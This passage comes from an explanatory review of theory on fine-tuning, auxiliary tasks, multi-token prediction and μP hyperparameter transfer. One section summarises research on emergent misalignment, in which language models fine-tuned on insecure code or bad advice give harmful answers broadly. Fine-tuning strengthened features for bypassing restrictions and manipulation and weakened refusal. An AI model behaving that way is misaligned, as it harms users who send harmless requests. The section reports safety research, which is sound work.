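Pretraining could help without supplying recognisable features, for example by giving the weights a sensible scale. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) tested this by cutting images into blocks and shuffling them, which destroys the shapes of objects but preserves much of the fine texture. Pretraining on ordinary images still helped somewhat on the shuffled ones, so part of what it transfers must be low-level statistics of images rather than features such as wings and wheels. They also found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed close in both weights and features. If two hospitals fine-tune the same public model, their networks may therefore share more weaknesses than if each had been trained from scratch, though that would need a separate test.

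Even when the pretrained features are exactly right, fine-tuning can damage them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained how, and a network with three weights is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced a feature

h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is already the right answer. The new last layer multiplies h by a weight v, so the ideal value is v = 1. In the fine-tuning data, however, x₂ is always zero. It might be a signal that only another hospital's scanner picks up.

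If fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and adjusts all three weights, it stops when v·b₁ = 1, since the network then fits every example. As in a deep linear network, the gradients for v and b₁ are each proportional to the other weight, so with small steps b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training therefore ends at b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. Because x₂ is zero in the fine-tuning data, b₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1. At the other hospital the network computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is wrong, although it made no errors on the fine-tuning data. A worse starting value, such as v = 2, leaves a larger error, with the network computing x₁ + 1.82x₂ after training.

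Training only the last layer avoids this, because b₁ and b₂ stay as they were and v goes to 1. But it cannot repair a pretrained feature that is wrong for the new task, and Lippl and Lindsey cite several studies in which full fine-tuning did better. Kumar and colleagues propose training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the error is already zero when the second stage begins, so that stage leaves the features unchanged. On a range of real datasets, they found that full fine-tuning was on average more accurate than last-layer training on familiar data but less accurate on shifted data. Their two-stage method was more accurate than full fine-tuning on both.

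This is one of the clearer cases in which analysing a simple model explained a failure and suggested a remedy that takes little extra computation. The remedy still depends on good pretrained features. Preserving the original b₂ would have been a mistake if it had measured a hospital's label instead of a sign of disease.

### Inherited shortcuts

A preference for old features applies to shortcuts as much as to core features. Suppose the bill and the background agree in every fine-tuning photograph, so that either can predict the label. Lippl and Lindsey's total penalty is then lowest when the two coefficients are proportional to their values of c. If pretraining gave the background a coefficient of 1 and the bill none, with γ² = 0.01, the fine-tuned network puts 99% of the weight on the background and 1% on the bill. If the two had started with equal coefficients, the weight would be split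 equally.

In the same model, a single photograph of a bird on the wrong background is enough to correct this, because only the bill then fits every label. In real networks, however, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that biases from pretraining can survive fine-tuning even when the data for the new task have been deliberately cleared of them. One likely reason for the difference is that large networks can memorise exceptions, while this model cannot. Another is that fine-tuning usually stops long before it has removed every feature the new task doesn't need. A leftover feature can have no effect on the new task's test images but still change the network's answer when it appears in later images.

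Checking a fine-tuned network for brittle features requires knowing how pretraining affected each feature, as well as the feature's size and reliability in the training data, which were enough for the two-weight bird classifier. Developers who download a public model often cannot examine the data it was pretrained on. A clean dataset for the new task therefore does not rule out brittle features.

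### Features that pretraining discards

Pretraining can also remove information that a later task needs. Neural collapse is an extreme case, in which all the training images of a class have nearly the same features just before the last layer. If a network trained only to separate waterbirds from landbirds collapsed completely, gulls and pelicans would have identical features, and no new last layer could tell them apart.

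Chou and colleagues describe mixed evidence from larger networks. Galanti and colleagues (2022) showed that collapse can extend to classes the network has never seen, if it trained on enough classes with many examples of each. Images of a new class then gather in a tight cluster, which makes the class easy to learn from a few examples. Zhu and colleagues (2023) found instead that encouraging a network to learn varied, uncorrelated features improved its performance on shifted data. Chou and colleagues' own results favour the second view, because networks with lower-dimensional representations did worse on new classes.

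The number of classes may explain some of the disagreement. The averages of C classes span at most C − 1 dimensions, which is one for the bird classifier and 999 for a network trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. A new class can be separated from the others much more easily in 999 dimensions than on a line. This would not explain every result, since Chou and colleagues also found differences among networks trained on the same ImageNet classes.

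Transfer also depends on which layer the features come from. Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) and Harun and colleagues (2024) followed images of new classes through the layers of a single network. In the later layers, these images occupied fewer independent directions, and a linear classifier trained on them was less accurate because the network had discarded information present in earlier layers. Features from an earlier layer might therefore work better when the new task differs greatly from the old one.

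Developers commonly compare pretrained networks by their accuracy on ImageNet before choosing one. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) combined that accuracy with a measure of how varied a network's learned features are, and the combined score tracked performance on new tasks considerably better than accuracy alone. One measure of variety worked best when only the last layer was trained, and a different one worked best when the whole network was fine-tuned. The benefit of varied features is loosely consistent with the theory of task diversity, but neither measure follows from that theory, and neither shows which features are missing.

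### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The results so far concern performance on the new task, but fine-tuning also changes what a network does on everything else. Betley and colleagues (2025, 2026) fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on requests unrelated to code. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on a narrow task produces harmful or unwanted behaviour across a much wider range of prompts.

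It differs from the known tendency of fine-tuned models to refuse fewer harmful requests, because harmless requests can also produce harmful answers. Later work found the effect after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and advice about extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports it across model families and sizes, and with changes as small as a single *rank-1 adapter*. This adapter keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two vectors, a·bᵀ. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, that means training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The adapter shifts the layer's output along a, in proportion to the dot product of the input with b. If many kinds of prompt have a component along b, fine-tuning on code will affect them all.

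None of the theories above predicted this. The bounds from Du et al. and Tripuraneni et al. concern error on the new task, and a model that writes insecure code as instructed has low error. The bound from Ben-David et al. compares error on one task in two settings, so someone could have applied it here only if they already suspected that training on code might change answers to unrelated questions. The general point about inductive bias does apply, since the fine-tuning data are consistent with both a model that is careless only about code and one that is harmful in general, but it doesn't predict which one training will produce.

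The leading explanation is that the model already contains features for harmful or insincere behaviour, and fine-tuning strengthens them because that is an easy way to fit the data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Only 7–27% of the autoencoders' features shifted, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total change. In every model, training on bad examples amplified features for attempts to bypass restrictions, sarcasm, manipulation, and role-play in which the model stops acting as an assistant. It suppressed features for refusal, empathy and responses to a crisis. Fine-tuning on good examples from the same subject areas rarely produced misaligned answers, so fine-tuning alone does not cause the misalignment.

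These categories depend on interpreting what each feature represents, so experiments that intervene in the model are stronger evidence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified weights involved in harmful answers in one subject area and removed them before fine-tuning. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three areas tested. Removing weights identified in one area often reduced the effect of fine-tuning on another, as expected if different kinds of harmful training use the same mechanism.

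How much misaligned models share internally is less clear. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in the activations of separately fine-tuned models, and used a direction from one model to suppress the behaviour in another. It cautions that similar directions may come from different components, and that overlapping components may do different jobs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that different kinds of fine-tuning can produce qualitatively different misbehaviour, which a single shared feature would not easily explain. Many tests also score only the fine-tuned model, so researchers can mistake existing faults or a general loss of ability for misalignment caused by the training.

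*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the basic effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A handful of good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of that cure depended on the length of the answers in the two datasets. Once the lengths were matched, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Answer length might therefore explain some of the reported misalignment too. Such an artefact would less easily explain why removing weights found in one subject area reduces the effect in another.

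*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to forecasting the broad damage from narrow fine-tuning. The researchers tried several training schedules in search of a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without that damage. They found no strong example, which suggests that training tends towards the broad solution. They also showed that a model's activations for a test question, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Where activations for training and test prompts occupied similar directions, fine-tuning tended to shift them in similar ways. This resembles the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a training step on one input moves the output for another. However, activations alone don't show how aligned an answer will be, so a predictor of this kind has to learn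 from models that someone has already fine-tuned and tested. It could help identify which questions a known kind of bad training will affect, but it would not have predicted Betley and colleagues' first result.

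## Why do auxiliary tasks help, and when do they hurt?

Developers can train a network on two tasks at the same time instead of one after the other. If one of them is an auxiliary task, the loss becomes

L = L_main + β·L_aux

where β is the weight of the auxiliary task. The two tasks share the hidden layers, and each has its own output. Developers usually ignore the auxiliary output after training, so the auxiliary task can help only through its effect on the shared layers. The bird classifier, for example, might learn to trace each bird's outline during training even though nobody will need the outlines later. Researchers have proposed several explanations of why this helps, and they lead to different advice about which tasks to add.

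### Shared features

In *Multitask Learning* (1997), Caruana trained networks to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of death, so that doctors could treat those at lowest risk at home. The data covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The inputs were 30 measurements available before admission, such as age and pulse. The database also contained 35 lab results that usually arrive only after admission. These could not be inputs because doctors would not have them when deciding whether to admit a patient, so Caruana had the networks predict them as extra outputs.

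Among the half of patients this network ranked safest, 3.64% died, compared with 3.86% for a network trained on risk alone. Across five such groups, from the safest 10% to the safest 50%, the death rate was 6–12% lower with the extra outputs, though only three of the five differences were statistically significant. The gains were larger in two simpler vision problems. For example, the error in locating a doorknob in a robot's camera images fell by 24% when the network also learned to locate the edges of the door and its frame.

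In Caruana's experiments, auxiliary tasks helped because of the information in their labels. He shuffled the auxiliary labels among the training examples, so that they kept the same overall distribution but no longer matched the inputs. In each problem, the network then did about as well as one trained on the main task alone. If the extra outputs had helped only by adding useful noise to the gradient or speeding up learning in the first layer, the shuffled labels should have helped too. He also compared networks of many sizes to make sure that the extra tasks were not helping simply by using up spare capacity.

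Caruana proposed several ways the network could use this information. If two tasks need the same feature and their labels contain independent errors, the network can average out some of them. This also makes it easier to tell which inputs matter to the feature. In another, which he called eavesdropping, the feature is hard to learn from one task but easy to learn from the other. The bird classifier might get almost no signal about bills from the labels, because the background predicts those labels well. Tracing outlines would require it to locate the bill, and the main output could then use that feature.

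The tasks can also influence which of several solutions the network finds. Caruana constructed two tasks that shared one solution and had one alternative each. When neither task favoured either of its solutions, networks trained on both usually found the shared one. He then changed the first task so that it strongly favoured its alternative. The second task still favoured neither solution when trained alone, but in joint training the network usually learned the second task's alternative too, even though the first task could not use it. An auxiliary task can therefore lead the network away from a good solution to the main task.

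Joint training sometimes made results slightly worse. Caruana trained one network to predict what a robot would sense after moving 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres. Its error was 11% lower than that of separate networks at 8 metres, but 3% higher at 1 metre. The increase was not statistically significant, but Caruana suggested that joint training might often help hard tasks at the expense of easy ones.

### Fewer candidate solutions

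*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) explains the benefit by the number of solutions a learner must consider. A learner that considers too many needs a lot of data to choose among them, but one that considers too few may exclude the right one. Data from related tasks can help the learner find a small set that contains good solutions to every task. For instance, someone learning to recognise handwritten letters can discover from a few letters that small rotations don't matter, and then ignore them when learning the rest.

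For a network that learns shared features, Baxter proved that the number of examples needed for each task is at most of order

a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples each task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible features. With a = 100 and b = 10,000, and ignoring constants, a single task needs 10,100 examples. Ten related tasks need 1,100 each, and a hundred need 200 each. The later bounds on transfer learning have the same structure, because there too the tasks share the cost of learning the features.

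Under this formula, adding a single auxiliary task has only a modest benefit, since it at most halves the number of examples needed. But the formula treats all tasks as equally informative. An outline labels every pixel of a photograph as bird or background, while the main task has one label per photograph, so outlines might help more than that. The formula also assumes that one set of features suits every task. Adding an unrelated task may require a larger set of possible features, which would raise b.

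### Averaging out noise

*An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) calculates how much an auxiliary task helps in a simple model. A teacher network generates the correct answers for two tasks, and a student network with the same number of neurons learns to imitate it. Both tasks use the same hidden neurons, but each has its own output weights. The correlation ρ between the two sets of weights is 1 if the tasks are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The student already has the right output weights and learns only the hidden layer. It sees a new random example at every step, so it cannot memorise a training set.

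Random noise in the labels prevents the student from becoming perfect. Each update responds partly to the noise in the latest label, so the weights keep fluctuating around their correct values. The resulting error is proportional to the step size and to the variance of the noise. For linear networks with small steps and equally noisy tasks, Milanesio and colleagues showed that an auxiliary task multiplies this error by

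1 − ρ²β(1 − β)/(1 + β)

The error is lowest at β = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, whatever the correlation between the tasks. At that weight, the error falls by 17% if the tasks are identical and by 4% if ρ = 0.5. At β = 1 the auxiliary task makes no difference, and above that it raises the error, by 67% at β = 2 if the tasks are identical.

The case of identical tasks shows why. The student gets two labels with independent noise for each example, and the variance of their weighted average is (1 + β²)/(1 + β)² times that of a single label. But the second task also makes each step 1 + β times as large, which amplifies the fluctuations. The product of the two effects is (1 + β²)/(1 + β), which equals the formula above when ρ = 1.

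Much of the apparent benefit or harm can therefore come from the change in step size. Even without an auxiliary task, making the steps 17% smaller would lower the final error by 17%, although training would take longer. Milanesio and colleagues also analysed the case where the main task has weight 1 − β, which keeps the total weight at 1. If the two tasks have equal weight, the main task's error is half what it would be without the auxiliary task. For identical tasks, this is a real gain from averaging two labels. But the error also halves if the tasks are completely unrelated, because the main task's steps are half as large. An experiment that adds an auxiliary task without retuning the step size could easily give a misleading result.

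The best weight also depends on how noisy the auxiliary labels are. If δ is the ratio of the auxiliary noise to the main noise, measured in standard deviations, the best weight is

β = √(1 + 1/δ²) − 1

When the auxiliary noise is half as large as the main noise, this gives a weight of 1.24 and, for identical tasks, reduces the error by 38%. When the auxiliary noise is twice as large, the best weight is 0.12, which reduces the error by 6%, and any weight above 0.25 does harm. Two auxiliary tasks that are unrelated to each other but equally correlated with the main task reduce the error by twice as much as either would alone.

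With nonlinear neurons, the best weight varies with the details of the tasks. But Milanesio and colleagues found that, for small steps, another relation still holds:

ε_main + β·ε_aux = ε₀(1 + β²)

Here ε_main and ε_aux are the errors on the two tasks, and ε₀ is the main error without an auxiliary task. For a given β, the weighted sum of the errors is fixed, so a pair of tasks with a lower main error must have a higher auxiliary error. Simulations with two kinds of nonlinear neuron agreed with the theory.

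In this model the auxiliary task doesn't change the best solution, because the teacher's hidden weights are correct for both tasks. The theory therefore explains how an auxiliary task can reduce noise around a solution the network would have found anyway, but not how one could lead the network to learn a new feature, such as the bill.

A separate experiment suggests that auxiliary tasks can also affect which solution a network reaches. Milanesio and colleagues combined 30 teachers with 30 starting points for the student and calculated how training would proceed in each of the 900 cases. 457 students reached the error predicted for the correct solution without an auxiliary task, and 825 reached it with one. Some of the students that didn't reach it may only have been learning slowly, and the researchers describe the analysis as preliminary. Still, the difference is much larger than the reductions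 in error that the main theory predicts, so auxiliary tasks may help more by leading networks to a good solution than by reducing noise.

### Learning when rewards are rare

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. In some games it may go a long time without a reward and so have little to learn from. Auxiliary tasks can supply a training signal in the meantime. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues (2016) also trained agents to predict aspects of what they observed.

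Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied what such tasks do to an agent's features. Many agents estimate the value of each state x, meaning the total reward they can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. The estimate is

V(x) = φ(x)·w

where φ(x) is the list of features for that state and w is a list of output weights. If the agent has never received a reward, the correct estimate is zero everywhere, and the network can produce it by shrinking w to zero. The gradient for the features is proportional to w, so the features then stop changing. When a reward finally appears, the agent may have no useful features with which to predict it.

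How the agent learns matters too. A common method moves the estimate for each state towards the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state, where γ is slightly below 1. If there are no rewards and the estimates start at random values, any pattern in them fades at the rate 1 − γλ, where λ measures how well the pattern persists as the agent moves around. A difference between the estimates for two rooms persists if the agent rarely changes rooms, so λ might be 0.98. If a single move scrambles the pattern, λ is near 0. With γ = 0.99, after five units of time 86% of the difference between rooms remains, but less than 1% of the scrambled pattern does. For a while, the estimates contain information about the layout of the environment even though the agent has never received a reward.

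Lyle and Rowland proved that a network's features can pick up the same patterns if the network makes many separate value estimates from those features. But without rewards, the features still shrink towards zero. The agent can prevent this by inventing many random reward functions and learning to predict each state's value under all of them. These values are not zero, so the features cannot vanish.

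These random rewards can help even though Caruana found that shuffled labels, which have nothing to do with the inputs, do not. The value of a state under a random reward depends on where the agent can go next, so learning to predict it requires features that reflect the structure of the environment.

The proofs assume an unlimited number of auxiliary outputs with fixed output weights. When Lyle and Rowland let the output weights change in a small maze, a feature first resembled a smooth pattern, as the theory predicts, but later varied sharply between neighbouring squares. They also tested random rewards as auxiliary tasks in Atari games. As they had expected, the method generally did well where rewards were rare, but they tested only two such games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and a version of *Pong* they had modified to make rewards rare. The method also improved results in games with frequent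 rewards, which they had not expected, so preventing features from vanishing may not be the whole explanation.

Another popular hypothesis, which Lyle and Rowland credit to Bellemare and colleagues (2019) among others, is that auxiliary tasks force the features to support many different value estimates. This would help because the agent's value estimates change as its behaviour improves, and features that fit only the current estimates may not fit later ones.

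### Predicting part of the input

An auxiliary task does not need labels from people. In *self-supervised learning*, the network predicts one part of the input from another, such as a missing piece of a photograph from the rest of it. A simple calculation shows how predicting something already in the data can help with a different task.

Suppose that a network sees a bird's head, x₁, and predicts its feet, x₂. Suppose also that once we know whether the bird is a waterbird, the head tells us nothing more about the feet. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is then

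E[x₂ | x₁] = m_land + P(water | x₁)·(m_water − m_land)

where m_water and m_land are the average feet of the two kinds of bird. The only part of this that depends on the head is P(water | x₁), the probability that the bird is a waterbird. To predict feet well, the network must therefore compute exactly what the classifier needs, without having seen a single label. A last layer could then learn the classification from very few labelled photographs.

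The result assumes that only the kind of bird connects the two parts. If both parts include some of the background, water in one makes water in the other more likely, even among birds of the same kind, so the network lowers its error by encoding the water. This would happen even if each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water, because water in one part would still help to predict the other. A self-supervised task favours whatever connects the parts of the input, which may not be what the main task needs.

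### Predicting several words ahead

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In *multi-token prediction*, additional outputs predict the tokens after that. Caruana's robot similarly predicted what it would sense at several distances. Many recent models use multi-token prediction, including DeepSeek's V3 and V4 and Kimi K3, so it is an important practical test of auxiliary training.

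Multi-token prediction has had mixed results. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, trained language models of four sizes, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with and without three extra outputs for multi-token prediction. The standard form of the method made next-token prediction worse at every size. At the largest size, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 10.57 to 10.89. Average accuracy on standard tests was slightly lower at the three smaller sizes and about the same at the largest. After further training on code or mathematics, the largest model usually did slightly better if it had been trained with multi-token prediction. In one coding test, it solved 40.9% of the problems within 64 attempts, compared with 39.0% without the method. But on a test of 500 mathematics problems, it solved eight fewer.

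*KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean language model, also reports that multi-token prediction lowered a small model's average score by about two points, although it raised some individual scores by much more. The developers decided not to use it. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes the benefit as limited for smaller models.

Teoh traced the harm to one part of the auxiliary gradient. Take a token for which the extra output gives a probability p. By the time the model has read the intervening text, its ordinary next-token output gives the same token a probability q. Let x be 1 if the token really appears and 0 if it does not. Leaving out the output weights, the auxiliary gradient is

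p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The term p − q moves the extra output towards the model's own later, better-informed prediction. The term q − x depends on which token appeared. If p = 0.3, q = 0.6, and the token appears 60% of the time, then p − q is always −0.3, which raises the probability towards 0.6. But q − x is −0.4 when the token appears and 0.6 when it doesn't. On average q − x is zero, so it adds only noise.

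In Teoh's models, the noisy term made up about 80% of the auxiliary gradient in the shared layers. Its signal-to-noise ratio was less than a quarter of the other term's, and the gap widened as the models grew. This makes sense because a better model has smaller errors for the term to correct, while the randomness of the next token remains. The theory of noise reduction suggests another reason averaging may not help here. The labels for the two tasks had independent noise in Milanesio and colleagues' model, but in multi-token prediction the same token serves as a label for both tasks, so the network gets the same noise twice.

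Removing the noisy term from the shared layers improved the largest model's perplexity from 10.89 to 10.74. Its average accuracy rose to 57.3%, compared with about 56.8% both for standard multi-token prediction and for the model without an auxiliary task. Here a theoretical analysis led to a better algorithm, but the differences in accuracy are small, and the corrected method still had higher perplexity on text like the training data than ordinary next-token training.

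Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) instead proposed, in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, that exact future tokens are too hard to predict. They trained models to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this did better overall on nine standard tests than next-token training and two forms of multi-token prediction. The two explanations are compatible, because the order of tokens may be both easier to predict and less noisy than the exact tokens.

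Multi-token prediction can also speed up text generation, because the extra outputs can draft several tokens that the model then checks together. In Teoh's largest model, this made generation about 1.7 times as fast. Developers may adopt the method for its speed, so its popularity is weak evidence that it produces better features.

### Choosing a task and its weight

One way to judge an auxiliary task is to compare its gradient with that of the main task. If g_main and g_aux are the two gradients for the shared weights, one small step changes the main loss by approximately

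−η(|g_main|² + β·g_main·g_aux)

The auxiliary task speeds up the main one if their gradients point in similar directions, and slows it down if they point in opposing ones. Suppose that g_main has length 1, g_aux has length 3, and the angle between them is 120°, so their dot product is −1.5. If the auxiliary loss has weight β = 1, the step raises the main loss. With β = 0.5, the step lowers the main loss, but only a quarter as fast as without the auxiliary task.

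Teoh used a version of this test on the activations in the shared layers. A step along the useful part of the auxiliary gradient lowered the next-token loss, and a step along the noisy part raised it. The test takes little compute and can reveal a conflict early. But it covers only one step, so it can miss the benefit of a task that slows the network at first and later provides a feature the network could not easily have learned from the main task alone. The measured gradients are also noisy, so two useful tasks may appear to conflict on a small batch.

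Developers can also search for auxiliary tasks automatically. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method called MAXL, in which a second network generates the auxiliary labels. The main network trains on both the real and the generated labels, and the second network adjusts its labels so that training on them improves the main network's performance on the real task. Developers don't have to guess which task will help, but the generated labels depend on how they measure performance. If the background predicts the real labels, the second network might well generate labels that cause the main network to learn more about backgrounds.

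Other methods change the task weights during training. *Socialized UAV Cross-Task Learning* (2026) cites ForkMerge as an example of a method that reduces negative transfer by adapting the optimisation. Theory offers little help with these choices outside simple models. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees that an auxiliary task will benefit the main one, and that developers have to tune its weight.

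### Do auxiliary tasks make a network less brittle?

Caruana's pneumonia result comes from patients in the same database as the training data, and the theory of noise reduction assumes that the data never change. We can't tell from either whether an auxiliary task would make a network rely less on a shortcut.

The two-weight bird classifier shows how an auxiliary task could change which feature a classifier follows. After one training step, the background contributed 20 and the bill 1, and each contribution grew with the square of the feature's size. Suppose the classifier reads these features from a hidden layer, and learning to trace outlines has made that layer respond five times as strongly to the bill but no differently to the background. The bill then contributes 25, so the classifier follows it when the two features disagree, even though the photographs and main labels haven't changed.

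Learning to trace outlines may not help, however. To trace a bird, a network has to find where the bird ends and the water begins, so it may also learn to represent water more strongly. If the response to the background grew fivefold as well, the background would again contribute 20 times as much as the bill. Whether outlines help therefore depends on which feature the task strengthens more, and that is hard to know without training the network.

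Brown and colleagues' shortcut test, which used the patient's age as the second task, provides some evidence from real X-rays. When age was strongly linked to the disease, networks that encoded age more strongly tended to have more uneven errors. An auxiliary task can therefore make a network more or less brittle, depending on whether it strengthens or suppresses a shortcut. But designing a task to suppress a shortcut requires already knowing what the shortcut is.

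Developers who don't know what the shortcut is could still choose auxiliary tasks that require features they believe are relevant, such as a bird's shape or a patient's lab results. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure of whether such a task has worked. A network can score 95% on photographs like those in the Waterbirds training set by using the background alone, so an auxiliary task could remove most of its reliance on the background and raise that score by no more than five points. The improvement would be much clearer on photographs of waterbirds on land.

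## Has theory produced better learning algorithms?

Some of the methods in earlier sections came from analysing simple models. One is to train the last layer before fine-tuning the rest, and another is to remove the noisy part of the gradient in multi-token prediction. Both helped, but such cases are unusual. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, say that people still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error". To judge whether more theory would lead to better algorithms, we can look at what the inventors of some well-known methods understood beforehand.

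### Keeping features changing as a network grows

The clearest case in which theory came first is the *maximal update parameterization*, or μP. It is a set of rules for how the starting weights and step sizes should change with a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer. According to Microsoft's *µTransfer*, μP's developers first introduced it in a study of infinitely wide networks, as the rules that let such networks learn features as fully as possible, and found its practical use later.

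A small example from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, shows the problem it solves. A network with n hidden neurons and no nonlinear function computes f(x) = (v·u)x, where x is a single number, u holds the weights into the neurons and v the weights out of them. Under the usual settings, each entry of u starts with a size of about 1 and each entry of v with a size of about 1/√n. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 changes v to v + θu and u to u + θv, where θ depends on the error. The output is then

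(v·u + θu·u + θv·v + θ²u·v)x

The term u·u is the sum of n squares, each about 1, so it is about n. With x = 1 and θ = 0.1, the output jumps by about 100 in a network with 1,000 neurons and by about 1,000 in one with 10,000.

Dividing the step size by n prevents the jump, but the entries of u then change by only about three millionths when n is 1,000. The hidden activations depend on u, so they barely change, and the network is in the lazy regime. μP instead starts the entries of v at about 1/n and uses step sizes of 1/n for v and n for u. The step then adds θu/n to v and θnv to u, so each entry of u changes by about θ and the output changes by about 2θ, whatever the width.

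Simon and colleagues describe a more general result. When a rule scales these settings by powers of the width, and training neither blows up nor becomes trivial, the network approaches one of two limits as its width grows. The features stay frozen during training in one limit and change in the other. Requiring the features to change leads to μP.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

If a step size has the same effect at every width, the best step size for a small network may also be best for a large one. Developers can then tune the training settings on the small network and copy them to the large one. This is called *hyperparameter transfer* and, unlike transfer learning, it doesn't reuse learned weights or features.

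Yang and colleagues showed that this does not work well under the usual settings. When they widened a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, the best step size changed by roughly a factor of ten. With μP, it stayed about the same.

They then tried 256 combinations of settings on a version of BERT with 13 million parameters and copied the best settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned public version. When they copied settings from the small model without using μP, training diverged.

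For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, they tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters, using 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model trained with these settings had a loss of 1.98 on new text, compared with 2.03 when they retrained it with its original settings. They acknowledge that the retrained model used a different form of attention by mistake and that the μP model used higher numerical precision, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the settings.

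An experiment on translation was better controlled. Yang and colleagues ran the whole search 25 times, either on the full-sized model or on one a quarter as wide, with the same total amount of computing. The median translation score was 35.33 when they searched on the narrower model and 35.00 when they searched on the full-sized one. But the software's default settings, which were presumably tuned carefully, scored 35.40. Transfer thus made the search more efficient, but the settings it found were no better than the defaults.

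Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, do not transfer well, and Yang and colleagues warn that the method may not be enough when fine-tuning on small datasets. Developers have still adopted it. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models that used variants of μP, including Falcon-H1 and Command A.

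### Why the transfer works

The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works. Transferring settings from a small network to a large one is useful only if the best settings stop changing with width before performance stops improving. Yang and colleagues called it a theoretical puzzle that the settings stabilize first. *μpscaling small models* (2026) notes that formal proofs of transfer exist only in simple cases, and *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first proof, for linear networks.

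Kosson and colleagues found that one of μP's main assumptions fails early in training. When an update changes a layer's weights W by ΔW, the layer's output Y changes by ΔY, and

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = r·‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

where ‖·‖ measures overall size and r measures how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs, relative to how well the existing weights do. μP assumes that r grows with the square root of the width. In a network 16 times as wide, r would be four times as large, so each update should be four times smaller relative to the weights.

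When Kosson and colleagues trained language models, r soon fell to about 1 at every width they measured, so the smaller updates were a mistake for most of training. One likely reason is that the theory assumes the width of a layer is larger than the number of tokens in a batch, but their batches contained about a million tokens, far more than the width of any layer. Each example's effect on its own output was therefore outweighed by the effects of all the others.

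Transfer still worked because of *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With the optimiser they used, a version of Adam, the relative size of the updates, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, eventually settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. Other researchers had already found that dividing η by 16 and multiplying λ by 16 gives the best transfer. This leaves ηλ unchanged, so the relative size of the updates settles at the same value at both widths. μP's correction therefore matters only near the start of training, when it makes the updates smaller. Kosson and colleagues got much the same benefit by starting with smaller steps and increasing them gradually, though μP was slightly more stable at large step sizes.

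Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) give a different explanation in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They identified four differences between μP and the usual settings and tested all 16 combinations. Almost all of μP's benefit came from giving a larger step size to the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token. Other layers add up contributions from all n neurons, so their step sizes must shrink as n grows. A lookup involves no such sum, and shrinking its step size slows learning and makes training unstable.

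These results concern different questions. Kosson and colleagues studied the effect of reducing the step size in the hidden layers, while Kalra and Barkeshli compared μP with a scheme that reduces it everywhere. The second result partly supports the original theory, because Yang and colleagues had warned that a step size small enough to stabilise the output would leave the word embeddings of a wide network almost unchanged. They were right about this fault, but three other changes they recommended seem to have made little difference.

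μP has not always beaten simple curve-fitting. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained language models of four sizes with several step sizes and fitted a formula to the best ones. According to the formula, doubling the model's size lowers the best step size by 14%, and doubling the amount of data lowers it by 22%. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, setting the step size either with this formula or with an extended version of μP. At both sizes, the models that used the formula did better on tests of general knowledge.

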